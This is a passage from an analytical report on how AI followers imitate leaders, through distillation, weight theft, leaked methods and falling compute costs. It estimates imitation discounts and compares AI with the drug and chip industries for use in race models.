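Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent, according to IBTimes UK. Anonymous sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published technical evidence for this. If it is true, a follower's access depends on the leading company with the weakest defences, and a race model with a single leader would overstate what one company's defences can achieve.

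Governments may also change how much knowledge leaks to followers. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the White House told agencies in a memorandum of 5 June to work with companies against malicious distillation. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Meta and Microsoft also signed it. Nearly all large developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so a general ban on distillation would affect American companies too.

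China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had privately said in July that they were open to acting on cases of intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation itself is not illegal. A model that covers several years should therefore let leakage from distillation change when companies or governments change their rules.

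### A stolen model is a one-time jump

None of these accusations involves stolen weights, so they are not evidence of how often weights are stolen. Stealing a model's weights would save a follower far more on that model than distillation could. If a leader spent $100 million on a model and a thief obtained it for $1 million, c for that model would be 0.01, not counting what the thief spent on running it.

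That running cost can be high. Lambert and Brand say that just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies at once. This matters most if developers use their best models to speed up their own research, because the leader would get much more help from the same weights.

The weights also don't include the training data, the failed experiments or the staff who would build the next model. Suppose a follower is eight months behind a leader and both improve at the same speed. If the follower steals the leader's current model, it catches up at once. But if it learns nothing from the theft, its own research takes eight months to reach the stolen model's level, and by then the leader is eight months ahead again. To keep up, the follower would have to steal every new model as soon as the leader finished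 it.

The average cost therefore depends heavily on how often the follower can steal. If c is normally 0.60 but 0.01 for a stolen model, stealing one of ten equally expensive models lowers the average only to 0.54. Stealing every second model lowers it to about 0.31.

Anyone can legally download open-weight models, so they give some evidence of how little a company learns from having the weights alone. Lambert says that American companies entering this market have found it hard to match the best Chinese models, since training a model that people want to use takes a lot of institutional experience. He and Brand placed no American company among the top five makers of open models in July 2026. But some of these companies may have preferred to develop their own design, so their difficulties don't prove that a determined copier would fail.

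A thief would also learn from the model. It could generate as much training data as its chips allowed, without paying for access or risking being blocked. It could also see the hidden reasoning and full probabilities that paying customers don't get. The eight-month example therefore gives a minimum for the follower's gain, and the theft could shorten its lag on later models too.

### What East Germany's spies achieved

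The best measurement of state theft comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. A 2017 version of the study describes the data as the entire flow of information from these informants. They linked this information to the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each industrial sector, which let them examine whether the gap narrowed more in sectors where East Germany received more information.

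They found that it did. Without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The figure in the 2017 version was 10.3 per cent, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2020), a summary by an American think tank. Comparing sectors could mislead if the state also invested more in the sectors it spied for, since those might have caught up without the espionage.

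ITIF reports that West Germany was still 3.6 times as productive as East Germany in the end. The published estimate implies that the ratio would have been about 4.2 without the spying. Two decades of theft therefore closed only about 5 per cent of the gap that would otherwise have remained.

The spying programme nevertheless cost only €11 million, and ITIF puts the return at more than 500 to 1. That return can't be converted into a value of c, because the factories and engineers that put the information to use surely cost far more than the spying. The benefit varied between sectors. In electronics, espionage raised productivity by 41 per cent, according to the 2017 version.

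Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains, so the average value of a stolen document would be a poor guide to the value of the next theft. The imitation hazard, λ, models such thefts better than a steady flow of leakage does, but only if it measures the rate of the rare valuable thefts rather than of all successful ones.

Glitz and Meyersson also found that East German sectors gained more from espionage if they were already closer to West Germany's level. Perhaps those sectors had more people and equipment able to use what the spies sent. With a constant catch-up rate, φ, a follower that is further behind would instead gain more from leakage each year. If AI developers resemble East German industry in this respect, φ should be lower for a distant follower than for a close one.

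## How much of the saving is imitation, and how much is falling cost?

According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A company that started in 2021 would have paid less than half a per cent of the 2017 price, even if it knew nothing about any particular rival's work.

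The cost ratios from replications combine the saving from imitation with the saving from falling costs. To separate them, we need to know how fast costs were falling while the follower was behind.

### Taking out the general fall in costs

Let d be the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year, and L the imitation lag in years. Then

observed cost ratio = imitation discount × d^(−L)

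We express the imitation discount as a multiplier, which is the follower's cost divided by what it would cost to repeat the leader's project when the follower does its own. In the invented example, the late starter spent 60 when the leader could have repeated the project for 75, so the multiplier is 0.80. A value of 1 means imitation saved nothing, and a lower value means it saved more. The multiplier equals the observed ratio times d^L.

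DeepSeek's R1 used perhaps a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, and it came out 4.3 months (0.36 years) after o1-preview. The table shows how much of that saving is imitation and how much is falling cost, for three values of d from the research described below.

| Yearly fall in cost (d) | Fall over 4.3 months | Imitation discount | Saving still to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.15 | 6.7-fold |
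| 6-fold | 1.9-fold | 0.19 | 5.3-fold |
| 60-fold | 4.3-fold | 0.43 | 2.3-fold |

Even at the fastest of these rates, the fall in costs during the delay explains only part of the tenfold saving. Costs would have to fall about 600-fold a year to explain all of it.

But these values depend on Epoch AI's guess at how much compute o1 took. If it took half as much, all three discounts double, to 0.30, 0.38 and 0.87. The discounts also cover only the compute for final training. And the lag runs from one release to the other, so if OpenAI had finished o1-preview six months before releasing it, the discount at a sixfold yearly fall would be 0.47 instead of 0.19.

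The remainder also includes anything DeepSeek did well by itself, and DeepSeek had an unusually efficient base model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures how much efficiency varies, using the training compute of 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A fivefold difference between two models is therefore not unusual and could arise without any imitation.

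### The same saving after two years

The longer the lag, the more of a tenfold saving comes from falling costs. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. The observed ratio is 0.1, as it was for R1. But if costs fall threefold a year, they fall ninefold in two years, so the imitation discount is 0.90 and nearly all of Mosaic's saving came from the delay.

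A threefold fall may be too slow here, because Mosaic's saving is in dollars. Better chips make each operation cheaper without changing the number of operations in a training run, so d has to include cheaper chips when the ratio is in dollars, but not when it is in compute, as it is for R1. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cites a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5-fold a year over six decades. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, d is 4.2 and Mosaic's discount is about 1.8. A value above 1 means that Mosaic paid more than the general fall in costs would predict, which leaves no visible saving from imitation.

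This result also depends on the price of the original. Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. With that figure, the observed ratio is 0.04, and the discount is 0.35 if costs fall threefold a year. Mosaic's price is also the company's own claim.

Meta's replica of GPT-3, OPT-175B, had a similar lag of 23 months, and its total computing cost was about 0.12 times that of the original. Cottier thought that chips had become up to six times as efficient by then. Adjusting for the full factor of six raises the ratio to 0.73, before any allowance for better algorithms. That allowance should be small, since Meta was deliberately reproducing an older model. Better chips alone could therefore explain most of the saving.

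### How fast does the cost of a capability fall?

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next piece of text. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its number of parameters and amount of training data. Their version allowed the same number of parameters and amount of data to produce fewer errors each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold fall a year (1.8 to 6.3). Later writers usually round this to three.

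This estimate covers only pre-training, not better fine-tuning or the reasoning training that o1 introduced, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure progress over many tests. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They could then work out b for every model and see how fast it rose among the leading ones. On their scale, k averaged 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

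The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies a 5-fold fall a year, the second 4-fold and the third 20-fold. Allowing for the statistical uncertainty in each estimate, the range is from no fall to a 50-fold fall a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the fall in compute without this equation. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The paper's final estimate, which also takes other research into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

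Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model to reach a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from competition between sellers and some from cheaper chips. To account for both, they looked only at open-weight models and divided by the fall in chip prices, which left about threefold a year for better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for the science test GPQA Diamond as 3.22-fold, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

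These are the costs of using a model, but the follower in a race has to train one. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which makes the training more expensive. Prices can also fall much faster when measured on a single test. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) quotes a 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of matching GPT-3.5, about 17-fold a year, but warns against comparing this figure with estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

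Mertens and colleagues separated the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between their first period and their last. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year. They left out reasoning models, and for some large closed models they had only rough outside estimates of compute.

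Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies and gives a guess of tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The last column below shows what each estimate implies for R1.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall (d) | Range | Discount for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 0.14 |
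| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open-weight models | 3 | 1.5–6.8 on GPQA | 0.15 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, without reasoning models | 3.5 | – | 0.16 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models on many tests | 6 | 1–50 | 0.19 |
| Epoch AI | A guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 | 0.23 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each score | 16–60 | 2–200 | 0.27–0.43 |

Epoch AI suggests that rapid progress helps explain how DeepSeek came close to o1 so quickly, especially if distillation helped. But Epoch AI guesses that costs fall tenfold a year, which is only 2.3-fold in 4.3 months. The remaining cost difference, more than fourfold, would have to come from some combination of distillation, other imitation, DeepSeek's own skill and errors in the o1 figure.

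### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates have not converged. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* (2026) still cited a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. Several estimates are close to three- or fourfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one study measured pre-training, another measured the price of running a model, and Amodei was guessing.

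The estimate also depends on which level of performance researchers hold fixed. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), choosing an easy or a hard threshold could change an earlier estimate for image recognition about tenfold. Early models could reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so by that measure better algorithms seem to have saved little compute.

MIRI's method can overstate progress when the first model to reach a score used far more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute. The gap doesn't reflect a week of progress, but it makes the line for that score fall 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion below the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*,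 a rerun of the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowered the weighted average to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure.

A more basic difficulty is that d may not have a single value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's description of the results, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These experiments were tiny, and applying their results to commercial models means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also argues that progress has favoured large training runs, and that the usual equation is wrong to assume otherwise. If so, costs fall more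 slowly for a follower with a small budget than for a leader with a large one.

### Some of the falling cost is imitation

Dividing the general fall in costs out of a follower's saving understates how much of the saving came from imitation, because ideas that leaked from the leaders caused some of that fall. When OpenAI demonstrates a method and five rivals adopt it, all five need less compute than before. A researcher who measures algorithmic progress counts that reduction as progress, even though it came from imitation.

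The problem is worst with the highest estimates. MIRI set out to measure how quickly others match a level that some model has already reached, and it says in its full analysis that distillation and knowing that something is possible may speed this up. Distillation has an especially large effect on the estimates because researchers usually count only the training compute of the student model, not that of the teacher model it learns from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

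Comparing two models from one developer doesn't separate imitation from falling cost either, because the developer may have learned from its rivals between releases. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction in compute of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model was a reasoning model, and Alibaba released it after OpenAI and DeepSeek had shown how well reasoning worked.

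We can still put limits on the discount. The corrected value is right if leaked ideas caused none of the general fall in costs, and the raw ratio is right if they caused all of it, because the follower's whole saving then comes from imitation. If costs fall sixfold a year, R1's discount is therefore between 0.10 (the raw ratio) and 0.19 (the corrected value). If leaked ideas and everything else contribute equally to that sixfold fall, each cutting costs 2.45-fold a year, the discount is 0.14.

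For Mosaic, with costs falling threefold a year, the same limits are 0.10 and 0.90, so we can learn almost nothing from this case about how much imitation saved. Replications with short lags are much more informative if we know what the original cost. But the leaders have become more secretive about recent models, so the cases with the shortest lags tend to have the least reliable cost figures.

### Cheaper access for followers, better performance for leaders

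Falling costs help the leader as well as followers, so they don't necessarily narrow the gap between them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so by the time a follower can afford to match the leader's old model, the leader can build a better one.

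Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget, copies nothing, and benefits fully from the general fall in costs. It reaches the leader's present level once costs have fallen tenfold. That takes 25 months if costs fall threefold a year, 15 months if they fall sixfold, and 7 months if they fall 60-fold. The lag stays constant as long as both budgets do.

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the leaders, and Epoch AI's average for January to May was four months. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls three- or sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need copying or unusually good research of its own to keep up that well. A 60-fold fall seems to remove most of the need for copying, but only because that estimate already includes the savings from copying. Followers may also keep up because their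 research budgets are closer to the leaders' than the tenfold gap in total compute suggests.

Leaders also increase their spending. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. In the example, with costs falling sixfold a year, the lag would lengthen from 15 months to 20 if the leader's budget grew from ten times the follower's to twenty times. Leaders' costs may also fall faster than their followers' costs, because leaders keep some methods secret and some design their own chips.

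The findings of Mertens and colleagues are consistent with this. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute. Better methods mattered more for small models at levels that others had already reached. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a modest score needed 50 times less compute. Shared progress and company secrets contributed about equally to this reduction, so the compute needed by a follower with access only to the shared progress would have fallen much more slowly.

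The performance effect weakens when there is little left to improve. Programs for recognising handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a leader could gain almost nothing by spending more, while latecomers could match it ever more cheaply. A race to a fixed level of capability is similar in that falling costs eventually let every follower reach that level, but in an open-ended race the same fall in costs can leave followers as far behind as they were at the start.

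## Do pharmaceuticals and semiconductors predict imitation in AI?

The evidence on imitation in AI covers only a few years and a handful of developers. Drug companies and chip makers have imitated one another for decades, so evidence from those industries could fill some of the gaps, but only if imitation works similarly in AI. That depends on what an imitator has to copy, who can copy it and what slows them down.

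The active ingredient of a pill is usually a single small molecule, and a competent chemist can work out its structure. Most of the delay in copying the drug comes from patents and medical testing. A rival can also study a chip's circuits, but must then build a factory and learn to run it. An AI follower may copy weights, outputs or methods, and each presents different obstacles, so imitation in AI as a whole probably won't resemble imitation in either industry.

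### Generics, biosimilars and follow-on drugs

A generic drug contains the same chemical as the original. Its maker has to show that its version delivers the same substance to the body, but doesn't have to repeat all the original clinical trials, so copying is cheap. Generics are delayed by the patent on the original. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) puts the effective patent life of a new drug at about 11 to 12 years on average. The time before a generic appears therefore reflects how long the law protects the original, and depends very little on how hard the drug is to copy.

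A biosimilar is an imitation of a biological drug, which is a drug made by living cells, such as a hormone or an antibody. The drug depends on the cells and the process used to make it, and the original maker keeps many of these details secret. The imitator therefore has to develop its own process and then show that its product is close enough to the original. This takes longer and costs more than making a generic.

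Before the United States had a separate legal route for biosimilars, its regulators approved second versions of some biological drugs, and these give some idea of the time involved. A second company's genetically engineered insulin arrived 8.7 years after the first, and a second growth hormone after 1.4 years. Regulators approved two versions of the fertility hormone follitropin on the same day in 1997. These cases are only a rough guide to biosimilars, because the companies developed the second versions as new drugs.

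A follow-on drug, which critics call a "me-too" drug, has a similar chemical structure to an earlier drug or works in the same way, but it is a new molecule that needs its own clinical trials. A drug takes 10 to 15 years on average to get from discovery to approval. A company that waited for its rival's drug to go on sale before starting, as critics often assume companies do, would normally reach the market about a decade later.

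### Most follow-on drugs arrive too soon to be copies

DiMasi and Paquette identified 72 drug classes in which American regulators approved the first drug between 1960 and 1998 and at least one follow-on by 2003. The table gives the median wait for the first follow-on, calculated from their list, and the share of all follow-ons that had reached each stage of testing before regulators approved the first drug in the class.

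| First drug in the class approved | Median wait for a follow-on | Follow-ons already tested in humans | Follow-ons already in final-stage trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10.2 years | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 7.2 years | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 4.1 years | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 3.0 years | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 1.2 years | 96% | 67% |

The figure for the 1970s leaves out two classes in which the second drug arrived about 20 years after the first. By contrast, regulators approved the antibiotics Biaxin and Zithromax on consecutive days in 1991, and the painkiller Vioxx followed Celebrex by less than five months. In many recent cases, the first drug to reach the market was not the first to enter human trials.

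DiMasi and Paquette conclude that the companies were racing one another rather than imitating a proven success. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) added evidence from patent filings and reached the same conclusion. The 2011 study was partly funded by the drug industry, which has an interest in showing that follow-on drugs are not wasteful copies. However, the dates of trials and approvals make it unlikely that companies in the 1990s were imitating proven successes.

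The sample excludes classes in which nobody followed and rivals whose drugs failed in trials. It could also miss slow followers in the newest classes. To check this, DiMasi and Paquette looked for other drugs from 1995 to 1998 that had no follow-on yet but had a similar drug in trials. They found five. Even if all five eventually gained a follow-on, the median wait for that period would rise only from 1.2 years to 1.7.

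These drug companies resemble the "parallel developer" in the invented example at the start. Their imitation cost ratio, c, is probably close to 1, since each company pays for its own molecule and trials. The leading closed AI laboratories, which trailed one another by about three months on average, look similar. Part of the reason may be that they, like the drug companies, were working from the same published science at the same time. More drug companies began doing this when they moved from screening chemicals at random to designing them for known biological targets.

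Lags have also shrunk in many other industries. DiMasi and Paquette cite a study by Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort of 46 innovations, in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from about 33 years around 1900 to under 3.5 years for 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort attributed this mainly to skilled people changing jobs more, information spreading faster, more potential entrants and growing markets. A modeller who averages lags over a long history will therefore overestimate the current lag.

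### Patents protect molecules better than electronics

Surveys of manufacturers in the 1980s give two estimates of how much a patent adds to the cost of copying, in percentage points of the innovator's cost. Levin and colleagues based one on their Yale survey and took the other from Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner.

| Industry | Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner | Yale survey |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 30 | 40 |
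| Chemicals | 20 | 25–30 |
| Electronics | 7 | 7–15 |

If copying an unpatented drug cost 50 per cent as much as inventing it, a patent would raise that to 80 or 90 per cent. For an electronics product that started at the same 50 per cent, a patent would raise the cost only to between 57 and 65 per cent. Electronics firms can often avoid infringing a patent by designing a slightly different circuit that does the same job, but a drug company that changes a molecule even slightly has a new drug that needs new trials.

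The averages don't show how much the effect of patents varies between products. Among 33 products in Mansfield's data, patents raised the cost of copying by less than 20 per cent for 23, but at least doubled it for six. The innovating firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented products without patent protection, and most of those were drugs. Outside the drug industry, the share was below a quarter.

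AI is closer to electronics here because developers rely mostly on secrecy. A training method is a process, and according to Mansfield, firms found it much harder to tell whether a foreign rival was illegally imitating a process than a product. But weak patents needn't hold an industry back. Levin and colleagues suggest that chip makers might have progressed more slowly in the 1950s and 1960s if the law had strongly protected each firm's work, because each advance built on earlier ones.

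### How much a chip maker learns from its rivals

When a factory starts to make a new kind of chip, up to 90 per cent of its output may be faulty. The faulty share can fall below 10 per cent as the factory gains experience, a process economists call learning by doing. Raising the share that works, called the yield, is the main way to cut costs.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much of this learning reaches rivals. They had quarterly sales by 32 firms for seven generations of memory chip between 1974 and 1992. In simplified form, their model is

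unit cost = A × (own past output + s × rivals' past output)^(−b)

where A is a constant, b measures how fast costs fall with experience, and s is how much a rival's chip teaches a firm compared with one of its own. If s is 0, a firm learns only from its own production. If s is 1, it learns just as much from everyone else's.

They found that costs fell by about 20 per cent each time experience doubled, which makes b about 0.32. On average, s was 0.28 for rivals in the same country and 0.32 for rivals abroad, a difference that was not meaningful. A firm therefore learned roughly three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival's making one. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another type of memory chip and also found that firms learned mostly from their own production, and that it did not seem to matter much whether rivals were domestic or foreign.

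Suppose a leader has made 100 million chips and a follower 10 million. With no spillover, the follower's unit cost is about twice the leader's. If s is 0.3, the follower has as much experience as if it had made 40 million chips, and its unit cost is only about 35 per cent higher than the leader's. In practice, the follower also learns from firms other than the leader. In the data, an average of 18 firms made each generation of chip, so a typical firm learned more from all its rivals together than from its own output.

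The estimate of 0.3 is uncertain, partly because Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' costs and inferred them from prices and market shares. Their preferred method gave very imprecise estimates of s, so they made a simplifying assumption that made the estimates more precise but may have biased them upwards. Some of the learning may also have come through joint ventures or other deals, which don't count as leakage.

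*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a lower value of s, 0.14 for foundries abroad. Foundries are manufacturers that make chips for other companies, and the study used 17,089 survey responses from companies that bought chips from them between 2004 and 2019. An s of 0.14 means that a foundry learned about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of foreign output. The study also estimates that costs fell by about 22 per cent with each doubling of experience. In the example above, with s at 0.14 and b still at 0.32, the follower's cost would be about 59 per cent higher than the leader's.

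Goldberg and colleagues identified these spillovers largely from the prices of late entrants. When foundries in follower countries began making a type of chip, they charged less than the leaders. Learning from the leaders could explain this, but so could a temporary subsidy. The researchers could not rule out a subsidy, although they saw the same pattern in several countries. They also knew only which country's foundries filled each order, so they had to treat all the foundries in a country as one firm.

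These values of s are the closest counterparts in either industry to the spillover share, β. But s concerns production experience, while β concerns research effort, and a firm can learn a lot from a rival's research without learning how to run the rival's factory.

### Why a design leaks faster than the skill to make it

A competitor can learn a chip's circuits by reverse engineering it, but not how the factory adjusted its machines or which mistakes it made before getting the process right. The economist John Tilton wrote in 1971 (quoted in Irwin and Klenow) that much of what a chip maker learns either applies only to its own operation or can be transferred elsewhere only with the firm's technical help.

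Some of this knowledge is lost even when the firm does help. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields improved through deliberate work rather than automatically as firms produced more. Some of what engineers learned applied only to the place where they had developed the process, and firms effectively lost that part when they transferred a new process. However, IBM engineers reported in 1982 that their plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared the causes of faulty memory chips, and that yields rose at both. Plants can therefore share the skill if both work at it, but an imitator doesn't have the innovator's help.

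Firms act as if processes were valuable and hard to get back once they leak. Mansfield asked seven major chemical companies how they expected to exploit their research results abroad in the first five years. For entirely new products, they planned to use foreign subsidiaries in 72 per cent of projects and exports in only 4 per cent. For entirely new processes, they planned to keep the process at home and export what it made in 83 per cent of projects. AI developers do something similar when they sell access to a model but keep the weights and training methods on their own computers.

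### China and the limits of spillovers

China is the most important test of whether a well-funded follower can overcome this difficulty. Goldberg and colleagues find that China's support for chip making is comparable to that of other countries, relative to the size of its market, and that its policies resemble those of other Asian economies. Yet it has struggled to reach the technological frontier. They attribute this to China having had less access to foreign technology than American allies such as South Korea and Taiwan. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

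Japan's rise fits this account. According to the American National Academies, foreign technology saved Japanese companies crucial time and removed much of their uncertainty, though the companies also invested heavily in adapting it. The state-owned telephone company NTT then passed designs and production methods for memory chips to other Japanese firms at little cost. Such help makes followers faster, but Goldberg and colleagues stress that spillovers between countries depend on deliberate choices and that firms can cut a country off. Their data end in 2019, before the United States imposed broad restrictions on sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China, so their value of s may be too high for China today.

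Their figures also show that a follower can look better than it is when it does easier work. Between 2005 and 2008, every buyer from a Chinese foundry reported a yield above 75 per cent, compared with 89 per cent of buyers from Taiwanese foundries. But China mostly made older types of chip, which the industry already knew how to produce, while Taiwan was making the newest. AI tests that nearly every model passes can likewise hide how far a follower is behind.

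It is less clear whether a leader's experience carries over to its next product. Irwin and Klenow found only weak evidence of this, in two of seven generations of memory chip. Gruber found that it was pervasive in the chips he studied. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that making other types of chip gives a foundry 18% as much experience as making the same amount of the same type. The more experience carries over, the further ahead a leader can start each generation, and the less chance a new generation gives followers to catch up.

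### Which parts of AI resemble which industry?

The table compares the two industries with frontier AI.

| | Drugs | Chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Add 30–40 points to the cost of copying | Add 7–15 points in electronics | Developers rely mainly on secrecy |
| Regulation | Years of clinical trials | No comparable trials, but export controls | No comparable trials, but export controls on chips |
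| Tacit skill | Low for simple molecules, higher for biological drugs | High | Considerable, but nobody has measured it |
| Equipment | Widely available for simple molecules | Specialised, from a few suppliers | Advanced chips, which followers can rent or buy unless governments restrict them |
| Capital | Mostly for trials | About $2 billion or more for a factory | From hundreds of millions to billions of dollars a year for research computing |
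| Copying the finished product | Easy for simple molecules once the patent expires | Possible to trace the design, hard to manufacture | Almost free for anyone who has the weights |

A model's weights are most like a small-molecule drug, because a follower who has them can reproduce the product exactly. An open-weight model is like a drug whose patent has expired, but a closed model's weights have no set date for becoming public. Someone might steal them in the first week, or they might never leave the company, so we can't use the 11 to 12 years of a drug patent to estimate the imitation hazard, λ.

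Distillation resembles making a biosimilar. In both cases, the follower can examine what the original does but not the process that produced it, and has to build something that behaves similarly. But biosimilars are a poor guide to the cost of distillation, because the follower can use the leader's model to generate training data, while a biosimilar maker can't use the original drug to produce its own.

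Training a large model resembles manufacturing chips. Both require expensive equipment and much trial and error, and the finished product doesn't reveal what the developer learned along the way. The difficulty American companies have had in matching the best Chinese open-weight models, despite having the weights, fits this comparison. However, AI developers write much of what they know into software, which runs in much the same way on another company's computers, whereas a chip process often needs readjusting in a new factory. An engineer who changes jobs, or a thief who takes the training code, might therefore transfer more useful knowledge in AI than in chip making. If so, the values of 0.14 and 0.3 could be too low for AI.

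Chip making also affects AI directly, because AI developers need advanced chips. A Chinese developer may learn a new training method within weeks and still lack the computing power to use it at full scale. A race model that includes only the delay in copying software would overstate how quickly such a developer can catch up.

### Where both industries mislead

Imitation lags from older industries don't transfer to AI in calendar time. A wait of 1.2 years for a follow-on drug is short only relative to the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, about a tenth of that time. If an AI model took one year to develop, the same fraction would be about five weeks. Even this conversion is doubtful, because much of a drug's schedule is spent watching how patients respond, which more money can't speed up much.

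An AI follower can also save much more by waiting than a follower in pharmaceuticals or semiconductors, because the computing it needs may fall by a factor of three or more in a year. Clinical trials don't become several times cheaper every year, and chip makers must double their experience to cut costs by about a fifth.

Drug companies and memory-chip makers also know what they are trying to match. A 64K memory chip has to store 64K of data whoever makes it, and a drug has to treat a particular disease. AI developers compete on an open-ended range of abilities, so how far a follower lags depends on which abilities are tested. Researchers can give a single figure for the cost or time of copying a drug or a chip, but for AI they first have to decide what counts as having caught up.

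## How do these measurements become parameters of a race model?

A measured cost ratio or lag can be used in a race model's equations only with further assumptions. A cost ratio describes a single project, and a lag combines copying with the follower's own work, so a modeller has to decide how leakage affects the follower's progress before converting either measurement into a parameter.

### Three equations for leakage

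The spillover share, β, treats leaked knowledge as extra effort. The economist Michael Spence modelled it this way in a 1984 article on research that cuts firms' costs. In simplified form,

follower's effective effort = own effort + β × leader's effort

If the leader does 100 units of research, the follower does 60 and β is 0.35, the follower progresses as if it had done 95. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published a well-known two-firm version of this model in 1988. In their version, β is the share of a rival's results, rather than of its effort, that a firm gets for free. When β is above 0.5, firms that plan their research together do more of it than firms that plan it separately.

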